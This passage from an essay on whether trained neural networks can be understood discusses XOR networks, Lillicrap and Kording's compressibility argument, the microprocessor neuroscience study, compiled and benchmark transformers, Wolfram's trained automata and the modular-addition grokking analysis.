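| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | yes |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | yes |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | no |

These units switch fully on or off, while logistic units give values in between. The difference doesn't matter here, because if we multiply all nine numbers in the network by 20 and use logistic units, every answer comes within 0.0001 of the correct 0 or 1.

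So a group of units can compute something that none of its members could compute alone. The same three units, with the same wiring, can also get all four cases right in a second way. One hidden unit switches on when x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 is positive ("only the first"), and the other switches on when x₂ − x₁ − 0.5 is positive ("only the second"). The output unit now adds their two outputs and subtracts 0.5.

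The two networks have the same architecture, purpose and target function, and they make no mistakes that could distinguish them, but they follow different procedures. Someone who knew everything on Guest and colleagues' list would not know which procedure a given network used. An ablation would show which one it was. With its second hidden unit switched off, the first network wrongly answers yes to 1 and 1, while the second wrongly answers no to 0 and 1.

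A defender of the designers' view could point out that we worked all this out from the units and the wiring, which designers know, so nothing about a network has to remain a mystery in principle. But working it out was a separate task, and it was easy because there were only nine numbers. GPT-2 small has about 124 million, and knowing what each one multiplies doesn't tell anyone what they do together.

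*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* mentions mathematical results showing that sufficiently large networks can approximate broad classes of functions. Related results show that language models that write out intermediate steps and read them back can in principle carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can, given enough size and space. These theorems concern what a network could do with the right weights, not whether training finds them. But they make it hard to argue that a whole network is simple because each of its units is.

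### The level in the middle

Computer scientists who think we do not yet understand networks often argue, using Marr's levels, that we know the task and the implementation but not the algorithm in between. In the small example, this would mean not knowing whether the network checks for "at least one" and "both" or for "only the first" and "only the second".

Someone can know what a system is for and describe it with elegant mathematics, and still have very little idea what to expect of the neurons between its input and its output. *Implications of neural networks for how we think about brain function*, which discusses simple networks based on the control of eye movements, makes this point and describes those neurons as carrying "bits and scraps of signals" that offer few hints about what the network does.

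The missing level matters in practice. Someone who knows that a chess program looks only three moves ahead can set a trap that takes four. Knowing that the program is designed to win, or that it is written in C++ and runs on a particular chip, helps very little. The programmer chooses the search depth of an ordinary chess program, but nobody makes that choice for a trained network, so people have to find out what the network does.

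Guest and colleagues think the problem is the word "understanding", which they say is not a technical term in these debates and supports a narrative that sells artificial intelligence by mystifying it. That may be true of some uses of the word. But a researcher who asks which algorithm a network follows is asking about what Creel calls functional transparency. That question has a definite answer, and one ablation was enough to find it for the exclusive-or networks.

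Whether the designers understand their network therefore depends on what one wants to know. Knowing the units and the wiring completely settles whether anything besides arithmetic goes on inside it. This matters because people sometimes move from "we don't know how it works" to "so it might be conscious", and ignorance of an algorithm is no evidence for that. To tell whether the network will cope with inputs unlike any in its training, a person needs to know something about its algorithm.

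Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, stresses that a process is opaque in Humphreys's sense when the person who has to make a decision cannot survey its steps in time. By that measure, the engineers who built GPT-2 are no better off than its users.

### Whether the unknown part is only data

Someone who thinks designers understand their networks can accept that a part remains unknown and say that this part is the data. Training leaves a compressed record of a vast amount of text in the weights, and nobody knows everything in it. Nobody knows everything in a national library's catalogue either, but we don't say that librarians fail to understand how it works. Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* makes a similar point when it says that a language model responds to text by generating similar text, and that we know how that part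 works.

The comparison with a database is partly right. A network that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" must have learned the fact from its training data, since no algorithm could have produced it otherwise. But programmers write a database's search procedure separately from its contents, so they can understand the procedure without reading any entries. In a neural network, training sets both the weights that hold the contents and the weights that retrieve them, which are often the same weights, and nobody writes down the procedure.

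The data do not determine the procedure either. Imagine a network trained on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. It might store the answers, or it might learn to add the columns and carry. Both procedures reproduce the data perfectly, so a person who had read every sum could not tell which one the network used. A network that had stored the answers would have none for a new problem such as 250 + 319, while one that had learned to add the columns might get it right.

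Calling the stored data compressed makes no difference, because a compressed file is useless without a method for decompressing it, and a network has to learn that method as well. In GPT-2, some of the attention heads that Wang and colleagues found copy whichever name has appeared only once in the sentence. A list of 100 names gives 9,900 ordered pairs, and the same account of those heads covers all of them. That account is knowledge about the model rather than about any particular text in the training data, and nobody had it when OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019.

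### Understanding the recipe but not the result

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, agree with part of each side. They think we undeniably understand the code that defines and trains a network. A program that learns to recognise objects in photographs takes fewer than 100 lines, and students learn to write and explain such programs. The trained network has millions of weights, and its makers have a complete description of it and can inspect any part. But Lillicrap and Kording say nobody they know feels they grasp how it works. These people can point to the weights and the elementary operations, but they cannot otherwise say how the network tells a cat from a dog.

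They also describe what would change their minds. Researchers might develop a language, intermediate between the training code and the list of weights, for describing how a trained network works. If the language were good enough, a programmer could use it to write a strong image recogniser or Go player directly, without training. The exclusive-or network passes this demanding test because a person can choose all nine of its numbers by hand, but nobody could write GPT-2 that way.

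They say that we understand the recipe because it is short and people can do things with it. A programmer who knows how training works can change the architecture or the objective and use the result on a new problem. The weights alone, in their view, are not much use except for the exact task the network already performs. This claim about the weights no longer holds up well, since developers now routinely download weights that someone else has trained and adapt them to a new task with a little further training. They do so without knowing the learned computation, so being able to reuse something, including the recipe, may not be a reliable sign of understanding it.

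In *What Does It Mean to Understand?*, a short and rather eccentric reply, Ierusalem and Senin (2019) doubt that we even understand the recipe. Programmers who make a mistake in ordinary code can say why it is a mistake and how it will affect the rest of the program. When they make a bad choice in a deep network's architecture, they often can't, so they search for rules of thumb that happen to work. Ierusalem and Senin say we will understand neural networks when somebody who hears that the best model for a task has 100 layers can answer that 101 would be better.

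The test is strange, but the objection is fair. A person can understand each line of a training program without knowing what running it will produce, and can understand each unit in a network without knowing what the network computes. Lillicrap and Kording's students could explain what the line that sets the number of layers does, but few could explain why one number works better than another.

The recipe can sometimes reveal a good deal about the result, though. Whittington and Dorrell (2026) argue in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* that this is true of models of the brain. They start with the task a brain area has to solve and add a few simple biological facts, such as that neurons cannot fire at a negative rate and that energy and space are limited. They report that the resulting models predict brain responses down to what single neurons respond to.

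They think these facts narrow down the algorithms that a system could learn. Suppose a model has to carry two signals, a and b, in two neurons. It could give each signal its own neuron, or it could put a + b in one and a − b in the other and let the next layer separate them, with the same output. But a − b is sometimes negative, so a real neuron could carry it only by adding a constant level of firing, which uses energy. A brain that has to save energy is therefore more likely to keep the signals apart. If this sort of reasoning extends to language models, Lillicrap and Kording's advice to study the recipe was good, but they were too pessimistic about understanding the trained network. However, Whittington and Dorrell's evidence is about brains, and GPT-2's designers put no comparable limit on its residual stream.

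### Tic-tac-toe, Go and compressibility

Lillicrap and Kording think the trained network may never become understandable. They hold that people have so far understood only what they can describe compactly, and they doubt that a capable network can be described that way.

Lillicrap and Kording begin with tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games. Nobody needs to memorise them, because they say three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. One of these is probably to complete a line of three whenever possible. The rules are a compressed description of good play, and a child can learn them.

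Even if we count only reasonably likely games, with 800 moves and 100 options for each, Go has 100^800, or 10^1600, of them. Nobody knows a compact way to evaluate a position. People have tried for centuries to distil the game into instructional books, and Lillicrap and Kording think they have largely failed because the rules of good play have a *heavy tail*. A few rules cover everything in tic-tac-toe, but however long a list of Go's most important rules gets, the ones left out still carry a lot of information about how to play better.

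Lillicrap and Kording expect the same of any system that matches people at a broad range of tasks, because it would have to store many facts that don't follow from anything else. In their example, an adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that there is a famous song about red ones. No one could work this out from a general principle. People know roughly 30,000 categories of objects and, by one estimate that Lillicrap and Kording cite, more than a megabyte of information about their own language.

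Attempts to shrink trained networks give some support to this. In 2019, Lillicrap and Kording reported that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to fewer than about 100,000 adjustable numbers. Even the compressed versions were not in a form a person could understand. Simplifying a system for a complex task much further usually makes it perform worse, and a description of the simpler system then leaves out whatever made the original perform well.

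The number of possible games adds little support to this argument. In the game of Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With 100 heaps of up to 1,000 counters each, there are about 10^300 positions. But in 1901 the mathematician Charles Bouton published a complete strategy that fits into one sentence. The player writes the heap sizes in binary and leaves an even number of ones in every column. (This is exclusive-or again, applied to whole columns of digits.) Before Bouton, Nim might also have looked incompressible. A failure to find a compact description is therefore only weak evidence that none exists, although this doesn't make it likely that someone will find a one-sentence strategy for Go.

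A short description can specify a network exactly without explaining its behaviour. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely by playing against itself. Its weights depended on the rules of Go, the training code and the random numbers drawn during training. If every step of such a run is deterministic, a few pages of code and a random seed describe the finished network exactly. Measured strictly by the length of that description, the network is extremely compressible, but someone who read those pages still wouldn't know why it preferred one move to another.

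So the problem is that people lack a short description they can use without repeating a huge computation. Lillicrap and Kording may mean this, since their claim about Go concerns the "instantaneous" valuation of a position. If so, the balloon argument doesn't apply to Go. Facts about balloons are hard to compress because they are arbitrary. The rules of Go fit on a page, but good play is hard to summarise because the consequences of those rules are so complicated. These difficulties might need different remedies. Someone could understand how a model looks up facts about objects without listing the facts, much as one can understand an encyclopaedia's index without memorising its articles. Knowledge of good Go play may not divide this way into a simple procedure and a long list of contents.

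Others question whether understanding requires compactness. Ierusalem and Senin ask us to imagine a network with 1,000 weights and a program with 10,000 lines of code. They say we would still understand the code better, although it is longer. A 2022 essay on Transformer Circuits Thread, a website where Anthropic researchers publish their work, points out that an operating system compiled into machine code is an enormous string of numbers, yet people can often work out what such programs do. A network's weights are also a finite description of its behaviour, so the essay suggests aiming for a similar understanding of networks.

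AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* is less hopeful. It argues that complex systems do not easily reduce to simple mechanisms, and that more than a decade of research suggests step-by-step explanations of AI models may not work in practice. The operating system is easier to understand than a network in one respect, because people wrote it in separate parts, each with a purpose, and much of this organisation survives in the machine code. Training has no comparable need to keep a network's functions apart. The comparison therefore shows that size alone doesn't prevent people from understanding something, but not that they can understand a trained network.

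Lillicrap and Kording are less certain than their main argument suggests. They note that many things that once seemed impossible turned out to be possible, and that a trained network must be far easier to understand than a brain, because researchers have all the information about it and can run any experiment they like. They also suggest that someone might look for a proof that understanding such networks is impossible, or that an intelligence greater than ours might be able to understand them. They claim more firmly that, at present, we understand networks best through the way we make them.

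### Why a network is not like a gas

People who hope for a compact description often point to physics. A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, and nobody could list their positions and speeds, but a few quantities, such as temperature, pressure and volume, are enough to predict and control what the air does. Perhaps a few quantities could describe a trained network in the same way.

Lillicrap and Kording think this comparison with a gas is misleading, at least for brains. Gas molecules are interchangeable, and each collision wipes out most of the effect of earlier ones. A brain cell may be unlike any other, and its connections may reflect things that happened many years ago, so averaging over such cells discards what makes each of them useful.

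A network's behaviour can depend on which unit has which constant. Exchanging the speeds of any two molecules in the litre of air doesn't change its temperature or pressure. In the first exclusive-or network, the two hidden units differ only in their constants, which are −0.5 and −1.5. Exchanging them doesn't change their average, but it makes the network output "no" for every input.

Ierusalem and Senin reject the comparison for a different reason. They think temperature and pressure describe so little of what happens in a gas that an equally thin description of a network would hardly be worth having. That seems too harsh, since those few quantities are very useful to an engineer designing a steam turbine. Lillicrap and Kording also allow that a simplified model, such as one of how people move their eyes, might make useful predictions even though it leaves things out.

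The failure of the comparison with gases does not rule out a middle level of description, because averages are only one way to summarise a system. "At least one" and "both" are also descriptions above the level of the weights. They are shorter than the arithmetic, predict what the network will do if we switch a unit off, and don't require its units to be interchangeable. Lillicrap and Kording's objection applies to describing a network with a few overall quantities. Their other objection, that the account would be too long for a network like GPT-2, still applies to an account of the parts and what each contributes.

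### What nobody knows and what companies do not say

Guest and colleagues accuse people who call networks mysterious of helping to sell them. A company may well benefit if customers believe its product is too deep for anyone to understand. *The Black Box Myth* adds that the industry uses its own ignorance as evidence that it is right, that people should fear AI, or that nobody can properly regulate AI. But a claim can be good for business and also true, and *The Black Box Myth* accepts that researchers do not know precisely how a network produces its text.

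Claiming that trained networks are understood can be convenient too. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, stated that recent advances had resolved the black-box problem. Research at the time did not support this. For example, Wang and colleagues' 2022 study only partly explained one behaviour of one small model, GPT-2 small.

The sociologist Alondra Nelson, of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, builds on the work of the historian Robert Proctor, who uses the word *agnotology* for the strategic production of ignorance. His best-known case is the tobacco industry, which spent decades encouraging doubt about whether smoking causes cancer. According to Harvard's *The 2026 History of Science Frederick A. Jakobiec Public Lecture* (2026), the announcement of a lecture she was to give in April, Nelson argues that AI companies have refined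 these tactics into "algorithmic agnotology", exploiting technical complexity to obscure who is accountable.

*When the black box problem becomes the default message*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises another of her talks from 2026. According to the post, she says the industry seems to deliberately blur the line between what is unknowable or random in AI and what companies know but choose not to publish.

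Nelson's charge does not depend on Guest and colleagues being right. Even if nobody understands the computation a commercial model has learned, the company that developed it knows many other things about the model, including what data the company collected for training, what instructions it adds to users' prompts and how the model performed in internal tests.

Randomness is easy to misuse as an excuse for not explaining what a network did. Suppose a chat program gives a customer harmful advice, and the company replies that such systems are random and nobody can say why it happened. If the company had saved the random numbers, it could show exactly how the program drew every word. It could also run the same prompt a thousand times to find out how often the advice recurs. It might not be able to explain why the network gave those words the probabilities it did, but that is the only part it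 could rightly say nobody knows.

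## A deterministic system that standard methods failed to explain: the microprocessor study

Engineers already know how a computer chip works, so researchers can use one to test how much determinism and complete access help them understand a system. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, analysed an old chip with standard neuroscience methods and compared the results with the chip's actual design.

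### The chip, the games and the right answer

The MOS 6502, a processor from 1975, ran the Apple I, and a close variant, the 6507, ran Atari's first cartridge console. A team called Visual6502 dissolved the casing of several chips in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how the processor's 3,510 transistors connect. Each transistor is a switch with three terminals, and a signal at one of them controls whether current can flow between the other two. The team used this wiring diagram to build a simulation that gives the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

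Jonas and Kording ran three real Atari games on the simulated chip (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) and treated them as three behaviours of one animal. Each game started and ran for ten simulated seconds without a player, since the simulation had no joystick and ran at roughly a thousandth of the real chip's speed.

Jonas and Kording wanted the methods to produce the account of a processor that computer science students learn. The processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. If the instruction is to add the contents of two registers, which each store one byte, the decoder switches on the arithmetic unit, which adds them. The next instruction might save the result to memory. The arithmetic unit contains an adder for whole bytes, which is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Understanding a module at any of these levels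 means knowing how its outputs depend on its inputs. Jonas and Kording also mention a practical standard from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who asked in 2002 whether a biologist could fix a radio. By that standard, someone understands a system if they can repair a broken one.

Neuroscientists have no such answer to compare their results with. If they find a rhythm in a brain region, they cannot look up whether the brain uses it for anything.

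### Removing one transistor at a time

Neuroscientists learn what a brain area does partly by observing what people or animals can no longer do after it is damaged. Jonas and Kording damaged the chip by forcing one transistor permanently on, then restarted each game. They counted the chip as unable to run a game if it failed to draw the game's first frame.

| Games lost | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
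| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

Some of the 186 transistors stop only Donkey Kong when they are broken, but the designers cannot have put them in for that game, which came out in 1981, six years after the chip. Jonas and Kording explain that transistors carry out simple functions, such as part of an addition, that any program can use. Whether a broken transistor stops a game depends on whether the game needs that function before its first frame. Similarly, a typist with a broken Q key can write to Anna but not to Jacques, although the key has no special connection to Jacques.

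The 1,565 transistors with no effect aren't necessarily idle. If a transistor would already have been on whenever it mattered, forcing it on changes nothing. The test also couldn't detect a transistor that matters only when somebody moves the joystick.

Brown (2014) had imagined a similar study in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that people have hit with hammers, picks out those with display problems, and finds that their damage overlaps at the video card. She could then map which parts are necessary for which functions, and the map would be correct, but she would not learn from it how a computer works.

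### Recording everything

The other analyses left the chip intact and looked for patterns in its wiring and activity.

A tuning curve shows how a neuron's firing rate changes with some property of what an animal sees or does. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike, and plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the most recent pixel. A few transistors responded strongly to particular brightness levels. But Jonas and Kording knew that the five transistors they displayed had no direct role in setting brightness. The responses probably came from differences between stages of the game.

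In a sample of 64 transistors, most pairs showed little or no correlation, but a model that assumed the transistors switched independently failed badly at predicting how many would switch together. Neuroscientists have found the same pattern in neurons and hoped to learn from it how neurons interact. Since the pattern also appears in a chip whose parts interact very simply, it is weak evidence of how neurons interact.

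Jonas and Kording averaged transistor switching within small areas of the chip, much as some brain recordings average over many neurons. They found rhythms that differed between regions and a spread of power across frequencies similar to the brain's. The chip's rhythms are by-products of its computations and carry little information about them.

Jonas and Kording used an algorithm to group the chip's transistors by their wiring. It found several "types", although the chip has only one physical type. The groups partly matched the transistors' roles, since one contained those that store data. To find influences between regions, they used Granger causality, which tests whether adding signal X's past to signal Y's own past improves a forecast of Y. This correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that holds results of arithmetic. In Pitfall it failed to detect the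 accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it wrongly indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

Jonas and Kording used dimensionality reduction to approximate the activity of all 3,510 transistors as mixtures of six patterns over time. They chose six by hand because it gave the most interpretable results. When they compared the patterns with 25 signals known from the chip's design, some followed the ticks of the clock and another followed the signal for reading or writing memory. The chip needs these signals, but knowing that it has a clock doesn't explain what it computes. Without the list of known signals, the patterns would also have been hard to identify.

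Most of the methods found real structure, but none of them led to the instruction cycle or the adder. Neither randomness nor missing data can explain this failure, because the simulated chip is completely deterministic and Jonas and Kording had all the data.

### Two objections

The first objection is that a chip is not a brain. Jonas and Kording agree and list several differences: brains are analogue and massively parallel, a neuron has far more inputs than a transistor, and the brain evolved, while a small team designed the chip in a few years. A method could therefore fail on the chip and work on a brain. Regional averages, for example, should be more informative if neighbouring cells do similar jobs. But many of the differences make the chip the easier case, since it has fewer parts, one type of component and no noise, so anyone who expects a method to do better on the brain needs a specific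 reason.

Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* raises the related problem that nobody knows whether the brain has a hierarchy of modules like the chip's. If it doesn't, a method's failure to find the chip's hierarchy matters less. But then we may not be able to understand the brain the way we understand the chip. The same goes for a trained neural network, whose parts nobody planned.

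The other objection, that better experiments were available, is largely right. A researcher could load a program that only adds pairs of numbers, then damage transistors one at a time. Damage in the adder's lowest column would make sums wrong by small amounts such as 1 or 2, while damage four columns further up would make them wrong by amounts such as 16 or 32. The researcher could work out from this pattern that the chip adds in binary, column by column. Jonas and Kording say much the same, that removing transistors would have been far more informative if they had also controlled which code the chip was running.

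This limits what the study shows. Jonas's project page, *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, describes the goal as highlighting deficiencies in the understanding that current techniques produce. That is a much weaker claim than saying experiments cannot explain a processor. Still, only someone who already suspects that the chip follows instructions and does arithmetic would think of the adding experiment. Jonas and Kording admit that they could have searched for adders if they had known there were any. *Neuroscience needs behavior* uses the study as an example when asking whether examining the processor is the best way to find the processes behind behaviour.

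Neural network researchers are better placed than neuroscientists to run the experiment well. Wang and colleagues, for instance, chose exactly which sentences GPT-2 processed, but they had no known answer to check their circuit against.

### Networks compiled from known programs

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) suggested trying to understand trained networks in close analogy with microprocessors. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) made networks whose workings are known in advance, by writing a program first and then turning it into a network. They compare interpretability research without such networks to inventing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar shape.

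Their tool, Tracr, starts from a program in RASP, a small programming language whose operations match the parts of a transformer, the same type of network as GPT-2. It turns operations on one position into MLPs and operations that combine positions into attention heads. It then calculates weights that carry out the program, without any training.

One of their programs computes what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the input "xacx", it outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, an MLP marks each position with 1 if its letter is x and 0 otherwise, and an attention head then averages the marks up to the current position. The residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the fraction, so anyone can watch each variable change.

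Compiled networks are unnaturally tidy, so Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a compression of the residual stream. The letter-counting network worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. But compression changed how a number-sorting network worked, even though the training penalised departures from the original's activity. The compressed network still sorted almost perfectly, but the similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed at around 0.8, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. The original had a separate slot for each position a number could move to, while the compressed network apparently stored the position as a single quantity. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, the program from which the network was compiled was still a behaviourally faithful explanation of it, but no longer an explanatorily faithful one.

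In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained new networks to follow known programs. During training, they replaced the value of one step in the program with its value on a second input, made the same swap in the corresponding part of the network, and penalised the network if its output then differed from the program's. They also swapped the activity of parts that corresponded to nothing in the program, and penalised any effect on the output. This gave them 86 small transformers with known circuits and much more natural weights. The match may not be perfect. Setting the activity of parts outside the circuit to zero did affect the output, though Gupta and colleagues note that many researchers consider this test unreliable.

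They then tested five automatic methods for finding circuits on 16 of these networks. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit above a randomly chosen one from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing. An earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had not shown which of the two was better. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) reports median scores of about 0.95 for two newer methods on 16 networks of this kind.

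These scores are encouraging, but they measure success at finding which connections matter. Jonas and Kording had the chip's entire wiring diagram from the start, and still had to find out what the parts did. The test networks are also tiny and each performs one task. *TracrBench* (2024) points out that a method that can read compiled networks may fail on trained ones, whereas a method that works on trained networks should be able to read compiled ones. Lindner and colleagues accordingly call such tests a minimum bar. (Other researchers run a check from the opposite end, on networks with random weights that have learned nothing.)

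Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer. Researchers therefore judge circuits in these models by faithfulness, usually by replacing the activity outside the circuit and measuring how closely the output matches the full network's. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this measure on pairs of circuits of equal size. In each pair, they called a circuit better if it gave the same answers as the full network more often on new prompts, and checked whether it also scored higher on faithfulness.

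The score often ranked circuits wrongly. On one InterpBench task, with activity outside the circuit set to zero, it ranked an altered circuit above the true one in 71.7% of comparisons. The altered circuits it wrongly preferred matched the network's answers less often than the true circuit, by 61 percentage points on average. Replacing the outside activity with activity from other prompts worked much better, with error rates between 0.7% and 16.3% when the score compared two altered circuits. But for circuits that four automatic methods had found in ordinary pretrained language models, error rates were between 13.2% and 24.4% even with this replacement. Geng and colleagues argue that the replacement changes the inputs to the remaining parts, so a circuit can score well because it handles those unusual inputs. Restoring some of the original signals corrected 96 of the 100 persistent errors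 they tested.

They also judge which circuit is better by its answers, and a circuit can give the right answers by the wrong steps. The result therefore shows that faithfulness scores can mislead, but not how often researchers have found the wrong mechanism.

### Wolfram's trained automata

The 6502 and the compiled networks have readable mechanisms because people designed them in. The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram argues in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024) that training usually doesn't produce readable mechanisms. He makes the case with systems much simpler than neural networks.

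A cellular automaton is a row of coloured cells. At each step, a fixed rule gives every cell a new colour based on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. With three colours there are 27 combinations, so the rule is a list of 27 outcomes. Wolfram wanted a rule whose pattern, starting from a single coloured cell, would die out after exactly 40 steps. He started with a rule that did nothing, then repeatedly changed one outcome at random, keeping each change unless it moved the lifetime further from 40.

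The training worked, and although it involved chance, the automaton it produced is deterministic. Its rule fits on one line, and anyone can watch every cell. Even so, Wolfram could not find a recognisable procedure in it, such as a counter. The pattern develops in a complicated way that happens to end at step 40. Other runs produced other rules, which seemed to reach 40 in quite different ways.

Wolfram also trained *rule arrays*, in which training chooses which of two rules each cell follows at each step. When the target was a lifetime of 50 steps, he could build a readable solution by hand, using the second rule in one well-chosen place. Training by random changes usually missed this solution and found a messier one. In another test, the array had to compute left ⊕ centre ⊕ right ⊕ (centre and right), where ⊕ is exclusive-or. The array he built step by step from this formula was easy to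 follow but considerably larger than the trained ones. He compares machine learning to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around instead of making bricks that fit.

Wolfram's explanation is *computational irreducibility*. A process is computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to go through the steps. Some automata are not, such as rule 90, in which a cell becomes black if exactly one of its neighbours is black. Starting from one black cell, rule 90 draws Pascal's triangle with the odd numbers in black. There is a quick arithmetical test for whether an entry is odd, so the colour of a cell at step one million can be found without working through the earlier steps. Rule 30, whose formula is in the previous paragraph, looks no more complicated, but people have studied it for decades without finding a comparable shortcut for the colour of its middle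 cell.

Wolfram argues that training picks out irreducible processes that happen to do what we want, and that we should therefore not expect a general explanation of how a trained system works. Lillicrap and Kording reach a similar conclusion about compressibility, though they attribute it mostly to the complexity of the world and he attributes it to the nature of computation.

Nobody can forecast everything an irreducible system does faster than by running it, but people can still understand some things about it. Wolfram says that irreducible systems always contain "pockets of computational reducibility", and rule 30 has a simple one. The cell just outside each edge of its pattern always turns black at the next step, so the pattern grows by one cell on each side. After a million steps it will be exactly 2,000,001 cells wide, whatever happens in the middle. A safety engineer might be satisfied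 with a few guarantees of that kind about a network. Besides, people can easily run GPT-2, but they lack a description of what its layers do.

It is also far from certain that trained networks are irreducible in the relevant sense. Wolfram doesn't prove it even for his automata, and his evidence that they have no mechanism is mostly that he saw none in pictures of them. Somebody looking at a map of the 6502's transistor activity would not see one either. He also mapped what happens when one element of an array changes, but Jonas and Kording did something similar when they damaged one transistor at a time, and they missed a mechanism that was certainly there.

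His results also depend on the task and the training method. When he started from a uniform array and always made the single most helpful change, training produced what he calls a very "mechanical" solution to a lifetime problem, but the same method got stuck on a harder task. Nothing in a lifetime problem favors a general procedure, because it has only one starting pattern and one right answer.

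Some trained networks do contain short, readable programs. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) describes a method that reverses what Tracr does. The method translates a small trained transformer into an enormous RASP program, then removes every part that the network's behaviour doesn't depend on. When the network also handles inputs longer than those it was trained on, this often leaves a compact program, such as one that checks brackets by counting them. This makes sense because a computation that only happened to give the right results in training would probably fail on longer inputs.

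## Small networks taken apart almost completely: modular addition and proofs of performance

The best-studied readable program inside a trained network does modular addition, which means adding numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a whole number p, called the modulus. People do this with p = 12 when they work out times on a clock. If a shop opens at 10 and stays open for five hours, it closes at 3, because 15 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 3.

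Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The network has four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons. Its input is two numbers and an equals sign, and each number is an arbitrary token, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Training used 30% of them, and the trained network also got nearly all of the others right, so it can't simply have stored the answers.

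### Adding by rotating

Nanda and colleagues worked out that the network adds by turning numbers into angles at several frequencies, each a whole number k.

1. The embedding gives the number a the angle 2πka/p, which it stores as a cosine and a sine. This amounts to placing the numbers around a circle.

2. The attention heads and the MLP combine the two angles into the angle of the sum. They use identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

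3. The last matrix multiplication gives each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). A cosine is largest, at 1, when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens when c is the correct remainder.

With p = 7, a = 5, b = 4 and k = 1, each number is 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees further round the circle than the one before, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. The angles add up to 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the position of 2. That is correct, since 5 + 4 = 9, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. The second column of the table shows the scores of all seven answers.

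| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 1 and 2 added | k = 1, 2 and 3 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.223 | −1.123 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.623 | 0.401 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **2** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.623 | 0.401 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.223 | −1.123 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.901 | −0.277 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.901 | −0.277 | −0.5 |

With one frequency, the closest wrong answers score 0.623, but with 113 numbers on the circle they would score 0.998, and a slight error could put one of them ahead. Adding frequencies solves this because each one gives high scores to different wrong answers. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 and −0.990 at frequency 35, so the two scores almost cancel. The network relies on five of the 56 possible frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

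### The evidence, and what it left out

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except those five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the activity had been slightly harmful. Deleting the ten directions in the MLP's output that carry the cosines and sines of the five frequencies raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 (the natural logarithm of 113) that results from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

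Nanda and colleagues could describe 433 of the 512 neurons well with a short formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency. Replacing all 433 with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and didn't change the accuracy. This is much stronger evidence than Wang and colleagues had for the circuit in GPT-2, partly because Nanda and colleagues could test every possible input.

The account also explained an oddity in the training. The network got all its training sums right early on but failed on new ones until, after about 10,000 passes through the data, it quite suddenly began to get those right as well. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues tracked what was developing inside the network by measuring how well it did with only the five frequencies and how well it did without them. The network memorised its training sums in the first 1,400 passes. From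 then until about pass 9,400, the rotation mechanism grew steadily while the test score hardly moved. Then weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers, and the test score jumped. The sudden jump therefore had a gradual cause, which nobody could have seen from the outputs. However, Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come.

They knew what went into the MLP and what came out, but not how its neurons turned one into the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that researchers were still treating the MLP as a black box even in this classic example. The short formulas also did not describe 79 of the neurons well.

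### What another training run changes

Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks with the same set-up but different random seeds. All four add by rotation, but they use different frequencies.

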